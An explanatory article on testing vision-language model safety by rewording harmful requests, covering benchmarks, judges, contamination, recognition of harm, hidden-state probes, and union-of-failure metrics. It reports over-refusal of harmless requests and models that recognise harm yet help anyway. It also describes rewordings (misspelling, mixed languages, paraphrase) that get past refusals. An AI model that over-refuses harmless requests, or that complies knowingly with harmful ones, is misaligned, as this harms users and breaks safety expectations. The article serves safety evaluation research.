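# Text perturbation and chain-of-thought injection as tests of whether multimodal models recognise harmful content

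## Safety tests for vision-language models and why their wording is varied

A vision-language model, or multimodal model, is an AI system that takes images and text and answers in text. Researchers and developers test its safety by sending it harmful requests, often with a picture attached, and counting how often it helps. Most of these tests put each request in a single wording. Text perturbation means changing that wording while keeping the meaning, then running the test again. Here is a harmless request, sent with a photograph of a houseplant, in five versions:

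- Original wording: How do I move this plant to a bigger pot?
- Misspelt: Hwo do I moove this plannt to a biger pot?
- Two languages: How do I move cette plante dans un pot plus grand?
- Paraphrased: What is the right way to give the plant in this picture a larger pot?
- With a cue to reason: How do I move this plant to a bigger pot? Answer step by step.

Anyone who reads English and some French would give much the same advice five times. If a model gives good advice for some versions and not for others, the tester learns that its behaviour depends on something besides what the request means. (Models choose their words partly at random, so the tester first has to turn that randomness down to zero or repeat each version several times.)

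Replacing the plant with a harmful request turns the comparison into a safety test. If a model refuses the original wording but complies with the misspelt one, its refusal depended at least partly on the spelling. If it refuses all five wordings, the tester has better reason to think it responds to the meaning, though only for those five. The cue "answer step by step" leaves the request unchanged and asks for a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Chain-of-thought injection means adding either this kind of cue or ready-made reasoning to a prompt.

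### From words and pixels to an answer

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list. In current models, the list often has a hundred thousand entries or more. The model has a vector, a long row of numbers, for each token, and it works with these vectors rather than with letters. A common word such as "plant" usually has its own token. The misspelling "plannt" has none, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments, and the model has to infer the intended word from the fragments and the surrounding text. A typo that a reader barely notices can therefore change the model's input considerably. A paraphrase replaces most of the tokens, while adding "Answer step by step" leaves the existing tokens in place and adds a few.

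In the most common design of vision-language model, an image encoder divides the picture into a grid of small squares and computes a vector for each. A connecting network converts these into vectors of the size that the language model accepts. The language model then reads the picture and words as one sequence and writes its answer token by token. Rewording the request leaves the picture's part of that sequence unchanged, so a tester can vary the wording alone. The harm may still depend on the picture, as in some test items that Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) build in *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, where neither the picture nor the question shows the harm without the other.

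A model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones comes from its training, not its architecture. In pre-training, the model learns to continue enormous amounts of text, some of it harmful. Developers then train it further, using examples and ratings of answers, to help with ordinary requests and turn down dangerous ones. Turning down a request is called refusal, and turning down a harmless one is called over-refusal. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) traces a lasting weakness to this order of training, because the harmful material from pre-training stays in the model after safety training and a user can bring it out with the right prompt.

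### How a test arrives at a number

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) uses the term "refusal benchmark" for a set of harmful questions whose only safe answer is a refusal. SORRY-Bench, a text-only example, has 440 requests divided evenly among 44 categories of harm.

The judge is the person or model that labels the answers safe or unsafe. Large tests often use a model because they yield thousands of answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one such judge, a small language model built for SORRY-Bench. It was trained on 2,640 pairs of harmful requests and answers, in which people had marked each answer as complying or refusing.

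Suppose a benchmark has $N$ harmful requests, and $h_i$ is 1 if the judge labels the answer to request $i$ harmful and 0 if it does not. The unsafe-response rate is then

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

so that 30 harmful answers to 400 requests make 7.5%. A rewording study computes $U$ for the original wording and again for each perturbation, with the same model and the same judge. A model that refuses everything would score a perfect zero, which is why careful testers also count how often it refuses harmless requests.

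Safety results depend heavily on the question the judge answers. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of text-only models, two judge models were given the same answers. Llama Guard was used to measure the share with unsafe content, and WildGuard the share of refusals. Those shares need not add up to 100%, because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal, for instance when the model misreads the request and talks about something else. Garbled or mixed-language prompts can produce such answers, and judges handle them badly. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports unreliable safety judgments where a model's answers were incoherent. Using more than one judge can partly remedy this. For their multimodal test items, Zhu and colleagues use at least three, each of which gives a probability that an answer is harmful, and average those probabilities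 over the judges and several answering models.

### Why a fixed benchmark wears out

Developers collect training text from the internet, where public benchmarks are also posted. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) defines data contamination as the inadvertent inclusion of benchmark data in training, which inflates scores. Just as a model can score well on a mathematics test by remembering the answers, it could score well on a safety test by having learnt to decline those particular requests, and it may or may not decline others like them. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, points out that test items can also leak into the later training that gives a model its safety behaviour. This is not necessarily cheating, because known harmful requests are sensible training material, but it makes them much less useful for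 testing.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, measured how much three multimodal benchmarks overlapped with three public training sets. They counted a test image as contaminated if its automatic similarity score with some training image exceeded 0.9, which was true of 84.46% of images in the worst pairing. The share of items whose answer GPT-4 could also infer from the matching training image's caption reached 33.13%. These benchmarks test capabilities such as recognising objects, and overlap between data sets does not establish what a given model memorised. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) tested memorisation more directly, also for capability benchmarks. Text-only models filled in blanks in test questions, and they completed far more of them from public benchmarks than from a private one.

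Safety benchmarks can also be contaminated because their builders borrow from one another. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a text-only comparison of refusals in English and Somali, takes its 100 English requests from two older public collections, 50 from each. A new benchmark can therefore consist of sentences that may have been in models' training data long before its release.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models, text-only classifiers that screen what users send to a chatbot, on 1,300 published requests and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the new requests. The gap may reflect memorisation of the published requests, but the new ones were also subtler, placing the harm in context instead of stating it outright. Rewording existing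 items allows a tighter comparison because the tester changes only the wording and checks whether the score changes, although a drop can have causes other than contamination.

Even a benchmark that no model has seen stays as hard as it was on the day of its release, while models improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated once the leading models score close to the best result so far and statistics can no longer tell them apart. With $s_1$ and $s_5$ for the scores of the best and fifth-best model and $n$ for the number of test items, their index is

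$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

$R$ measures the gap between the models relative to the noise expected in that gap. In a hypothetical safety test of 400 requests, if the best model answers 99% safely and the fifth-best 97%, $S$ is about 0.81, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth-best model answers only 70% safely, $S$ drops below 0.001. Nearly half of the 60 text-only benchmarks in the study had saturated, and older ones were more likely to have done so. Keeping test data private to prevent contamination had limited effect, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

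Commercial models' safety scores are similarly close together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that reads images as well as text, introduces "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of its safeguards, and the results on single requests suggest why. On requests that touch on suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.6 gave harmless answers 99.75% of the time and refused 0.25% of benign requests, while three other Claude models gave harmless answers between 98.93% and 99.65% of the time. In conversations of several turns, the four models scored between 78% and 90%, which leaves room to improve, but the margins of error were around ten points, too wide to rank the models. Anthropic describes its multi-turn tests as "not intended as static benchmarks" and keeps extending them. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it reported an update to its tests on tracking and surveillance.

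*The Scales of Justitia* uses the phrase "seemingly safe" for high scores on old prompts that developers have since dealt with. Zhu, Tian and their co-authors make a similar complaint about vision-language models' scores, which cluster in a narrow range. They therefore select test items on which models disagree, since an item that every model passes, or every model fails, cannot separate them. On the resulting benchmark, the safest and least safe models score 70 percentage points apart. That selection rule should produce a wide gap, so the figure is better evidence of the benchmark's usefulness for ranking than of how far apart the models are in ordinary use.

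### Dynamic evaluation, from arithmetic to safety

Dynamic evaluation tries to solve both problems by producing new test items whenever the tester needs them. Krause and colleagues had already used the term in 2018 for a different method, in which language models keep adjusting to a text while they process it. Dynabench, a 2021 platform, renewed its test items but relied on crowds of human contributors, which is slow and expensive.

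*DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) automatically generates reasoning problems for text-only models. For an arithmetic problem, it builds a random tree of operations, puts numbers at the leaves and translates the tree into English. Even for a fairly small tree, the chance that two runs produce the same problem is below one in a trillion. Deeper or wider trees make harder problems. Several models with large claimed gains on public benchmarks did poorly on these problems.

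A tree of operations is of little use for a question about law or history. *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts from existing questions. In this method, also known as DyVal 2, one language model rewrites a question and another compares the result with the original and accepts or rejects it. If it is rejected, the first model tries again. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the accuracy of the text model GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84.40% to 68.86%. The drop cannot be attributed to rewording alone, because the changes also added irrelevant context and an extra wrong option. Human reviewers judged 94% of the rewritten questions equivalent to the originals. On 30 newly written questions, GPT-4 scored 60% both before and after the changes, which is suggestive, but the sample is very small.

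Yang, Zhang and their co-authors carried the scheme over to pictures in October 2024. They write a test item as an image $I$, a question $Q$ and a reference answer $A$, and transform it like this:

$$(I, Q, A) \rightarrow (\mathcal{V}(I), \mathcal{L}(Q), A)$$

Image edits ($\mathcal{V}$) add an object, remove one or extend the background. Text edits ($\mathcal{L}$) replace words, rephrase the sentence or add context. The original answer must remain correct after each edit, and a judge model checks this. Changes of wording alone had modest effects. GPT-4o scored 87.37% on the original MMBench benchmark, 86.61% with replaced words and 85.84% with rephrased sentences, but 81.10% with irrelevant context added. Rephrasing can easily change what a question asks. In the paper's own example, "How does photosynthesis work?" is reworded for a researcher as a narrower question about the differences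 between the light-dependent and light-independent reactions.

Capability testing continued in this direction. *KBE-DME* (2025) generates multimodal questions of adjustable difficulty, and *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) changes the task a model must perform.

Safety testers had reworded requests before, but in fixed sets. SORRY-Bench, for example, has 20 linguistic variations. In June 2025 *The Scales of Justitia* called for safety tests that keep changing, and the same year Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) presented *SDEval*, which they describe as the first such framework for multimodal models. Most of them work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as did several of the researchers behind the 2024 bootstrapping method they draw on. The study was published in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. *SDEval*'s text changes include all four from the houseplant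 example, and safety scores fell in every model tested.

Unlike capability tests, safety tests have no reference answer $A$. Wang and colleagues object that the earlier methods fit only multiple-choice questions. This is a little unfair to the bootstrapping work, which also covered yes/no questions and free answers, but all of those items had reference answers. For a harmful request, a plain refusal, a warning or an offer of help with something else might each be acceptable, in any number of phrasings. The verdict should remain "safe" however the request is worded, and the judge has to assess every answer afresh.

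## What it means to recognise harmful content

A model that handles a harmful request well usually identifies what the user wants, recognises that this would be harmful, declines, and writes nothing that helps with the harm. Recognition is the second step, and it is separate from whatever the model does next. A refusal rate measures only how often the model declines, although people often read it as a measure of recognition.

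Any of the four can occur without the others. A single word may cause a model to refuse a request it has not understood. A model may register the harm and help anyway, sometimes after a warning. It may also give a harmless answer without refusing.

*V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open multimodal models that accept video, using a judge model to sort each answer into refusal, harmless answer without a refusal, or harmful answer. When the prompt told the models to take harmful material in the video into account and gave eight worked examples, the share of harmful answers fell to 0.12% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.32% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen2-VL refused 99.4% of the time, but Qwen2.5-VL refused only 26.2% of the time because most of its answers were harmless without being refusals. Judged by refusal rates alone, Qwen2-VL would seem far safer than Qwen2.5-VL.

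### Four imaginary models

Four hypothetical models each follow a simple rule. The keyword matcher refuses any request that contains a word from a fixed list and answers everything else. The intent reader infers what the user wants, however the request is spelt, and refuses if that is harmful. The easily confused model does the same with clean text, but misreads misspelt text and responds off topic. The knowing complier infers what the user wants, classifies it as harmful and helps anyway.

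A tester sends each model a harmful request containing a word from the list, then the same request with that word misspelt, and finally a harmless question containing an alarming word, such as "How do I kill a program that has frozen?"

| Model | Harmful request | Misspelt version | Harmless request with an alarming word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matcher | Refuses | Helps with the harm | Refuses |
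| Intent reader | Refuses | Refuses | Answers helpfully |
| Easily confused model | Refuses | Gives an irrelevant, harmless answer | Answers helpfully |
| Knowing complier | Helps with the harm | Helps with the harm | Answers helpfully |

A perturbation test covers the first two requests. If the judge labels answers only as safe or unsafe, the tester can identify the keyword matcher, which goes from safe to unsafe, and the knowing complier, which is unsafe both times. The test cannot separate the intent reader from the easily confused model, since both are safe both times. This is a serious gap because a perturbation that makes a model worse at reading can then make it look safer, a known problem in multilingual tests called safety by failure. The tester can separate these two models by using a judge that distinguishes refusals from irrelevant answers, or by misspelling the question about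 the frozen program, which the intent reader would still answer properly.

The test identifies the keyword matcher only if the tester misspells the listed word. If a tester misspells three words at random in a twelve-word request, the chance that one of them is the listed word is 3/12, or 25%. Otherwise, the keyword matcher refuses both versions, just as the intent reader does. The harmless question identifies the keyword matcher every time, which is one reason to add over-refusal controls to a rewording study.

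Even a perfect judge can assess only how a model behaves, which may not reveal whether it recognised the harm. Suppose two models both refuse a harmful request, help when it is misspelt, and answer a harmless question. One fails to register the harm in the misspelt version, although it still understands enough to help. The other registers the harm in both versions, but training has tied its refusals to familiar spellings. Similarly, a model that recognises harm but complies anyway gives the same answers as one that sees no harm in anything. To tell such models apart, researchers need evidence other than their answers to these requests.

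### Asking for a verdict

An obvious test is to ask the model whether something is harmful. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a new benchmark, MMSafeAware, which has 1,500 pairs of an image and a sentence in 29 scenarios. In 1,000 pairs, the image and the sentence are each harmless alone but unsafe together. In the other 500, the over-safety subset, one of them looks unsafe alone but the combination is harmless, like the word "Shoot!!" with a picture of a basketball game. Three people checked every pair, and the researchers discarded 4.7%. Each model had to say, starting with "Yes" or "No", whether the sentence was safe given the image.

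People got 92.9% of the pairs right. The nine multimodal models, released between 2023 and 2024, scored between 43.5% and 66.7%. Two thirds of the pairs are unsafe, so a program that always answered "No" would also score 66.7%, and no model beat that. Claude-3 matched it and behaved almost exactly like such a program, labelling nearly all the unsafe pairs and 98.9% of the harmless ones as unsafe.

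A better measure of recognition is the gap between how often a model calls unsafe pairs unsafe and how often it calls harmless pairs unsafe. GPT-4o called 86.6% of unsafe pairs and 77.3% of harmless pairs unsafe, a gap of about nine percentage points. For people, the gap was over 85 points. The harmless pairs were meant to look alarming, so the models would probably do better on ordinary ones. Small differences between models mean little here because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Gemini 1.5's accuracy on the over-safety subset is 18.5% in one table and 29.9% in another.

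Some of the failures came from judging the sentence without properly considering the picture. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that decisions based on only part of the input were more common than errors from missing factual knowledge, such as GPT-4V's objection on copyright grounds to printing the first chapter of *The Three Musketeers*, which is long out of copyright. When they added a sentence asking the model to consider the text in the context of the image, Gemini 1.5's total rose from 65.5% to 73.3%, and GPT-4o's from 65.7% to 68.5%. These models could therefore use at least some of the information needed for a better verdict.

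*FALCON* (Xue, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had models judge the image, the instruction and the answer separately. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 84.06% of images, 88.56% of instructions and 93.13% of answers, while the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B agreed on 81.44%, 76.17% and 80.00%. Fewer than 20% of the instructions in the full data set are benign, so if the test items have the same mix, calling every instruction harmful would be right more than 80% of the time, which is better than Qwen's 76.17%.

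### Asking for the evidence

A one-word verdict can be right by luck or out of general suspicion. Li and Liu (2026), in *EviSafe*, therefore have models point to what makes a request dangerous. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, has 1,181 scenarios, each with an image and a user's message. One schematic example shows two household products that may be dangerous together, and the user asks whether combining them would work better. The model faces each scenario in three ways:

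- It answers the user normally.
- In a separate request, it reports the evidence without answering the user. It chooses between answering, answering with caution, warning and refusing, names the source of the risk (the text, an object, writing in the image and so on), and explains how image and text combine.
- It answers one to three altered versions of the scenario, 2,452 in all. In the household example, the user now asks about using the products separately, and the right response becomes a cautious answer.

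Most of the altered versions change the meaning of a scenario, so the model's response should also change, unlike in a perturbation test, where the response should stay the same. A model that refuses everything would pass a perturbation test but fail this one.

GPT-5.4 judged the results of eleven multimodal models against reference annotations. The normal answer was appropriate in 39.6% of the 12,459 cases, but the model also identified most of the evidence correctly in only 9.8% of all cases. In the other 29.8%, which Li and Liu call "heuristic success", the answer was right but the model had missed something important about the evidence or the source of the risk. In another 16.2%, the model identified most of the evidence correctly but gave the wrong answer, much like the knowing complier.

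Models were fairly good at finding individual clues. On a scale from 0 to 100, with half marks for partly correct reports, they averaged 71.4 for evidence in the text and 71.1 for evidence in the image, but only 43.6 for explaining how the two combined. This is a problem for any test where the harm lies in the combination, because a model can describe both the text and the image and still miss the harm.

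The altered scenarios separate recognition of danger from general caution. Claude Opus 4.6 treated 77.9% of the relevant unsafe originals as unsafe, and it stopped treating 74.9% of those as unsafe once the danger was removed. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision treated only 37.0% as unsafe, but it stopped doing so for 96.4% of those after the change. Claude flagged danger much more often, but it also remained cautious in about a quarter of the scenarios it had flagged after they were made safe.

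The evidence report is an imperfect test of recognition because asking for it changes the task. Doubao chose the right kind of response in 51.1% of its reports but only 31.0% of its normal answers, while LLaVA-OneVision did so in 15.2% of its reports and 27.6% of its normal answers. A good report therefore does not prove that the model recognised the harm while answering normally, and a model that recognises harm may still write a bad report because it explains itself poorly. Li and Liu accept this limitation and make no claim about what happens inside the models.

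The grading is also somewhat circular, since GPT-5.4 wrote most of the reference evidence and then judged the answers against it. Human annotators, working blind, agreed with its judgment of the normal answer in 92.5% of 200 sampled cases and with its evidence scores in 84.3%. This agreement supports the grading more than the references, because 1,136 of the 1,181 scenarios entered the benchmark without a final human review, apart from 23 spot checks.

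Zhang and colleagues found a similar split between perception and action in their video models. When asked to label four attributes of the harmful videos, the models were right between 81.1% and 95.5% of the time. When the same kind of video came with a harmless-sounding question on the same topic, they gave harmful answers an average of 48.33% of the time, compared with 35.84% when the question was openly harmful. Failure to perceive what the videos show cannot fully explain these answers. Labelling a video's contents correctly shows understanding, but a model could describe a scene accurately without registering that helping with it would be harmful.

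### Reading the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and their recognition of harm sometimes appears there in plain words. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,018 reasoning traces from four open text-only models and sorted all 56,931 sentences into 16 categories. Two of these bear directly on recognition. Risk Acknowledgement covers sentences in which the model notes a possible harm without deciding what to do about it. Refusal Suppression covers sentences in which the model recognises that it should refuse and then overrides that judgement.

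Refusal Suppression sentences show a model recognising harm and complying anyway, but they are rare. There are 296 of them, or 0.52% of sentences, so at least seven in ten traces contain none. Risk Acknowledgement is about ten times as common, at 5.13%. In 70% of the traces that moved into carrying out the harmful task, the five sentences before they first did so contained neither a safety concern nor an attempt to justify helping.

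The models may still have recognised the harm in those 70%. The median trace has 49 sentences, so a concern could easily appear before the last five, and a model can recognise harm without writing it down. The collection is also limited to traces that an earlier project labelled harmful or partly harmful. It can show that recognition and compliance occur together, but not how often recognition leads to a refusal, because the successful refusals are missing.

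The labels partly depend on whether the model refuses. Kakkar and colleagues label a sentence such as "this activity is illegal" as Risk Acknowledgement if a refusal follows, and as Performative Safety if harmful help follows. This is reasonable for describing what a sentence does in a trace, but it means the labels cannot be used to test whether acknowledging a risk predicts refusal. People labelled 691 sentences with fairly good agreement. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full collection.

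Automatic monitors often fail to make these distinctions. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity scored above 0.85 macro F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when separating harmful sentences from the rest, but only 0.46 to 0.50 when distinguishing all 16 categories. The best ready-made language model reached 0.56, and a small model trained on the collection reached 0.64. An automatic count of harms that a model recognised but overrode would still contain many errors.

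### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

With an open model, researchers can examine the vectors the model computes as well as the text. Each layer of a language model updates a vector, called a hidden state, for every token, and each hidden state can draw on all the tokens before it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied hidden states at two positions in three text-only models. The first position is the last token of the user's request. The second is the end of the markers that the chat software adds after the request to show that the user has finished.

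At each position, they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused, giving a centre $m_{\text{harmful}}$, and of harmless requests that it answered, giving $m_{\text{harmless}}$. For a new request with hidden state $h$, they calculated

$$s(h) = \cos(h, m_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, m_{\text{harmless}})$$

where the cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A positive score means that the request lies closer to the refused harmful ones.

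When a model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, harmfulness and refusal go together, so the score could reflect either. The two can be distinguished when the model mistakenly accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. In these cases, the average score at the last token of the request followed harmfulness, placing accepted harmful requests with the harmful group and refused harmless requests with the harmless group. After the closing markers, the average score instead followed whether the model was about to refuse. Removing the markers also made refusals rarer, especially for Llama3-Instruct-8B, whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

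This correlation could be a by-product of something else, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened. They subtracted one centre from the other to get a direction, which they added to the hidden states while the model was processing the prompt. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the answer for harmless requests from the normal "No" towards "Certainly", as if the model classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This is the best evidence so far that a model's judgment of harm can change separately from its tendency to refuse.

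How often a model complies with a request it still represents as harmful appears to vary widely between models. The researchers used the sign of the harmfulness score, averaged over layers, to detect whether a model represented a request as harmful. Among harmful requests that the models had accepted, this detector correctly flagged 93.9% for Llama2-Chat-7B, but only 59.3% for Llama3 and 54.6% for Qwen2-Instruct-7B. Most of these failures in Llama2 therefore look like recognition without refusal. For each of the other two models, over 40% look like failures to recognise the harm, unless the detector missed it.

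*HARC* (2026) also finds that the two directions separate in certain layers, and reports the same structure in five families of text-only models. Evidence for vision-language models is less direct. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares questions about an image with requests to locate something in it. In two models, harmful requests to locate something lay closer to harmless text on the refusal direction than matching harmful questions did. In the video models that Zhang and colleagues studied, a harmful video with a harmless-sounding question usually produced a weaker refusal signal than openly harmful text. For MiniCPM-o-4.5, the signal averaged 10.79 for the video and 41.97 for the text. Both studies measured refusal, so neither shows whether the models registered the harm but failed to act on it.

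Information that a researcher can read from a hidden state may play no part in producing the model's answer. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites several studies, some of them multimodal, in which directions found by training a classifier on hidden states had no causal effect on the model's behaviour. The intervention by Zhao and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence than their clusters, although it too involved only small text-only models and a rather artificial question.

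The same measurements could show whether a model that answers a misspelt harmful request has failed to recognise the harm or has recognised it and failed to refuse. A researcher would compare the harmfulness and refusal scores for the original and misspelt wording. If only the refusal score dropped, the model probably still recognised the harm; if both dropped, it probably did not. Zhao and colleagues saw both patterns in requests that other people had altered to get past refusals. Persuasive rewriting sometimes lowered the harmfulness score, while other changes mostly lowered the refusal score. Outside testers cannot usually make this comparison with commercial models, whose hidden states are not public.

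## Measuring whether safety survives rephrasing

Testers who cannot look inside a model have to work from its answers. A rewording study gives them one answer for each request in each wording, and the way they add these up can change the conclusion. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if request $i$ gets an unsafe answer in wording $j$ and 0 if it gets a safe one, with $j = 0$ for the original wording. For $N$ requests, define

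$$U_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{ij}, \qquad V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\, y_{ij}, \qquad E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - y_{i0}) \max_{j \geq 1}\, y_{ij}$$

$U_j$ is the unsafe-response rate for wording $j$. The union rate $V$ is the share of requests that get an unsafe answer in at least one wording. New exposure $E$ is the share that get a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe answer in some other wording. These measures also work for multimodal models if the picture stays the same.

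Suppose a tester sends ten requests in three wordings, with these results:

| Request | Original wording | Paraphrase | Mixed languages | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 5 to 10 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Unsafe | 20% | 20% | 10% | 40% |

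The paraphrase fixed request 1 but broke request 3, so its failure rate is the same as the original wording's. Mixing languages makes the model look safer when judged by its separate rate. But the union is 40%, twice the rate for the original wording. New exposure is 20%, from requests 3 and 4. The union always equals the original rate plus new exposure, because each request in it failed either in the original wording or only when reworded.

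A single-wording rate, such as SDEval's score for paraphrased prompts, estimates how often people who write that way would get harmful help. The union of failures across wordings estimates how many requests would get harmful help with at least one of the tested wordings. It is not the chance that a user gets harmful help, since most users try only one or two wordings.

### Earlier work on prompt sensitivity

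Researchers first measured sensitivity to wording in capability tests of text-only models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, not the wording, for instance the capitalisation of a label or the punctuation after it. They defined the spread as a model's accuracy in its best layout minus that in its worst. The spread reached 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B on one task. The median was 7.5 points, although they sampled only ten layouts per task. Layout could also change which of two models scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout about 14% of the time.

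In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. Small edits had large and inconsistent effects. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. The researchers recommended reporting a model's average score across many wordings, or its score with the best wording if a developer plans to choose one and keep it.

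Both of these measures differ from a union, which counts a request as a failure if the model fails on it under any wording. The best-wording score uses one wording for the whole task. In the ten-request example, the worst single wording gives 20% and the union 40%.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to rephrasing came from rigid scoring. Many earlier tests compared the model's output with an expected string or compared the probabilities of fixed options, so a correct answer in an unexpected form could count as wrong. They tried 12 instruction templates on text-only tasks with seven models, some of which can also read images, and had a judge model decide whether each answer was right. On a science exam, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points under the old scoring to half a point with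 the judge. Human annotators largely agreed with the judge.

According to the human labels, 73% of the sampled questions were answered either correctly in all 12 templates or incorrectly in all 12. For the other 27%, correctness changed with the template, although inconsistent labelling may explain some of these cases. This matters for safety tests because average accuracy can be stable while many individual answers change, as in the ten-request example.

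### 370 harmful requests in five wordings

Zhou, Yao and colleagues applied this approach to safety in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (August 2026). They took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks: 100 each on physical harm, cyber abuse and fraud, and 70 on violent wrongdoing. They sent each request in five wordings to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The study used only text, although several of these models can read images.

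The researchers prepared four rewordings of each request in advance. For a harmless request such as "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?", they might look like this:

- **Paraphrase.** Google Translate puts the request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and then back into English: "What is the way to remove red wine from a white shirt?" The researchers accepted a result only if its spelling was neither nearly identical to the original nor very far from it.
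- **Chinese translation.** Google Translate puts the whole request into Chinese.
- **Mixed languages.** A program keeps the English sentence and translates its noun phrases into Chinese: "How do I get 红酒 out of 白衬衫?"
- **Indirect question.** A language model turns the request into an indirect or hypothetical question: "How might someone get red wine out of a white shirt?"

Preparing the texts in advance avoids two errors. A tested model that has to rephrase harmful requests may refuse or soften them. If the prompt tells the model to translate a request and then answer it, the result depends on the model's translation skill as well as its safety. Translation software does not refuse, and every model received the same text. The indirect questions are a partial exception, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote them and was also one of the five tested models.

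No rewording was consistently the most dangerous. Averaged over the five models, the unsafe-response rate was 12.4% for the original wording, 12.5% for the Chinese translation and between 7.9% and 11.1% for the other three rewordings. The researchers compared each rewording with the original for each model, making 20 comparisons. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the requests whose label changed between safe and unsafe and checks whether more changed in one direction than chance would explain. After a correction for running 20 tests, six differences were significant. The rewording lowered the unsafe rate in five of them. In the sixth, GPT-4o-mini with the Chinese translation, 24 responses became unsafe and 2 became safe.

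The other 14 comparisons are weak evidence that rewording had no effect, because only 26 labels changed in a typical comparison. With so few changes, the test has a good chance of detecting an effect only if at least 78% of them are in the same direction.

The unsafe rate sometimes fell without a rise in refusals. DeepSeek-V3 refused the indirect questions more often than the originals (85.7% against 77.3%), and its unsafe rate fell from 18.9% to 6.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, mixing languages cut unsafe answers from 14.9% to 6.5%, but refusals also fell, from 71.4% to 63.2%. The share of answers that were neither refusals nor harmful therefore rose from about 14% to about 30%, assuming the judge rarely marked an answer as both. Some of these may be sensible, harmless replies. Others may reflect safety by failure, or may be answers that Zhou and colleagues cut off at their 256-token limit before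 anything harmful appeared.

The unions were well above the single-wording rates:

| Model | Original wording | Worst single wording | Union of five | New exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

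DeepSeek-V3 looks least safe in the original wording, but Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest union. The union exceeded the worst single wording by between 3.3 points (GPT-4o-mini) and 12.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Zhou and colleagues stress that the 95% confidence intervals for these gaps exclude zero, but the size of the gaps is more informative, because a gap cannot be negative and is zero only if one wording catches every request that any wording catches. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval runs from 9.5 to 15.7 points.

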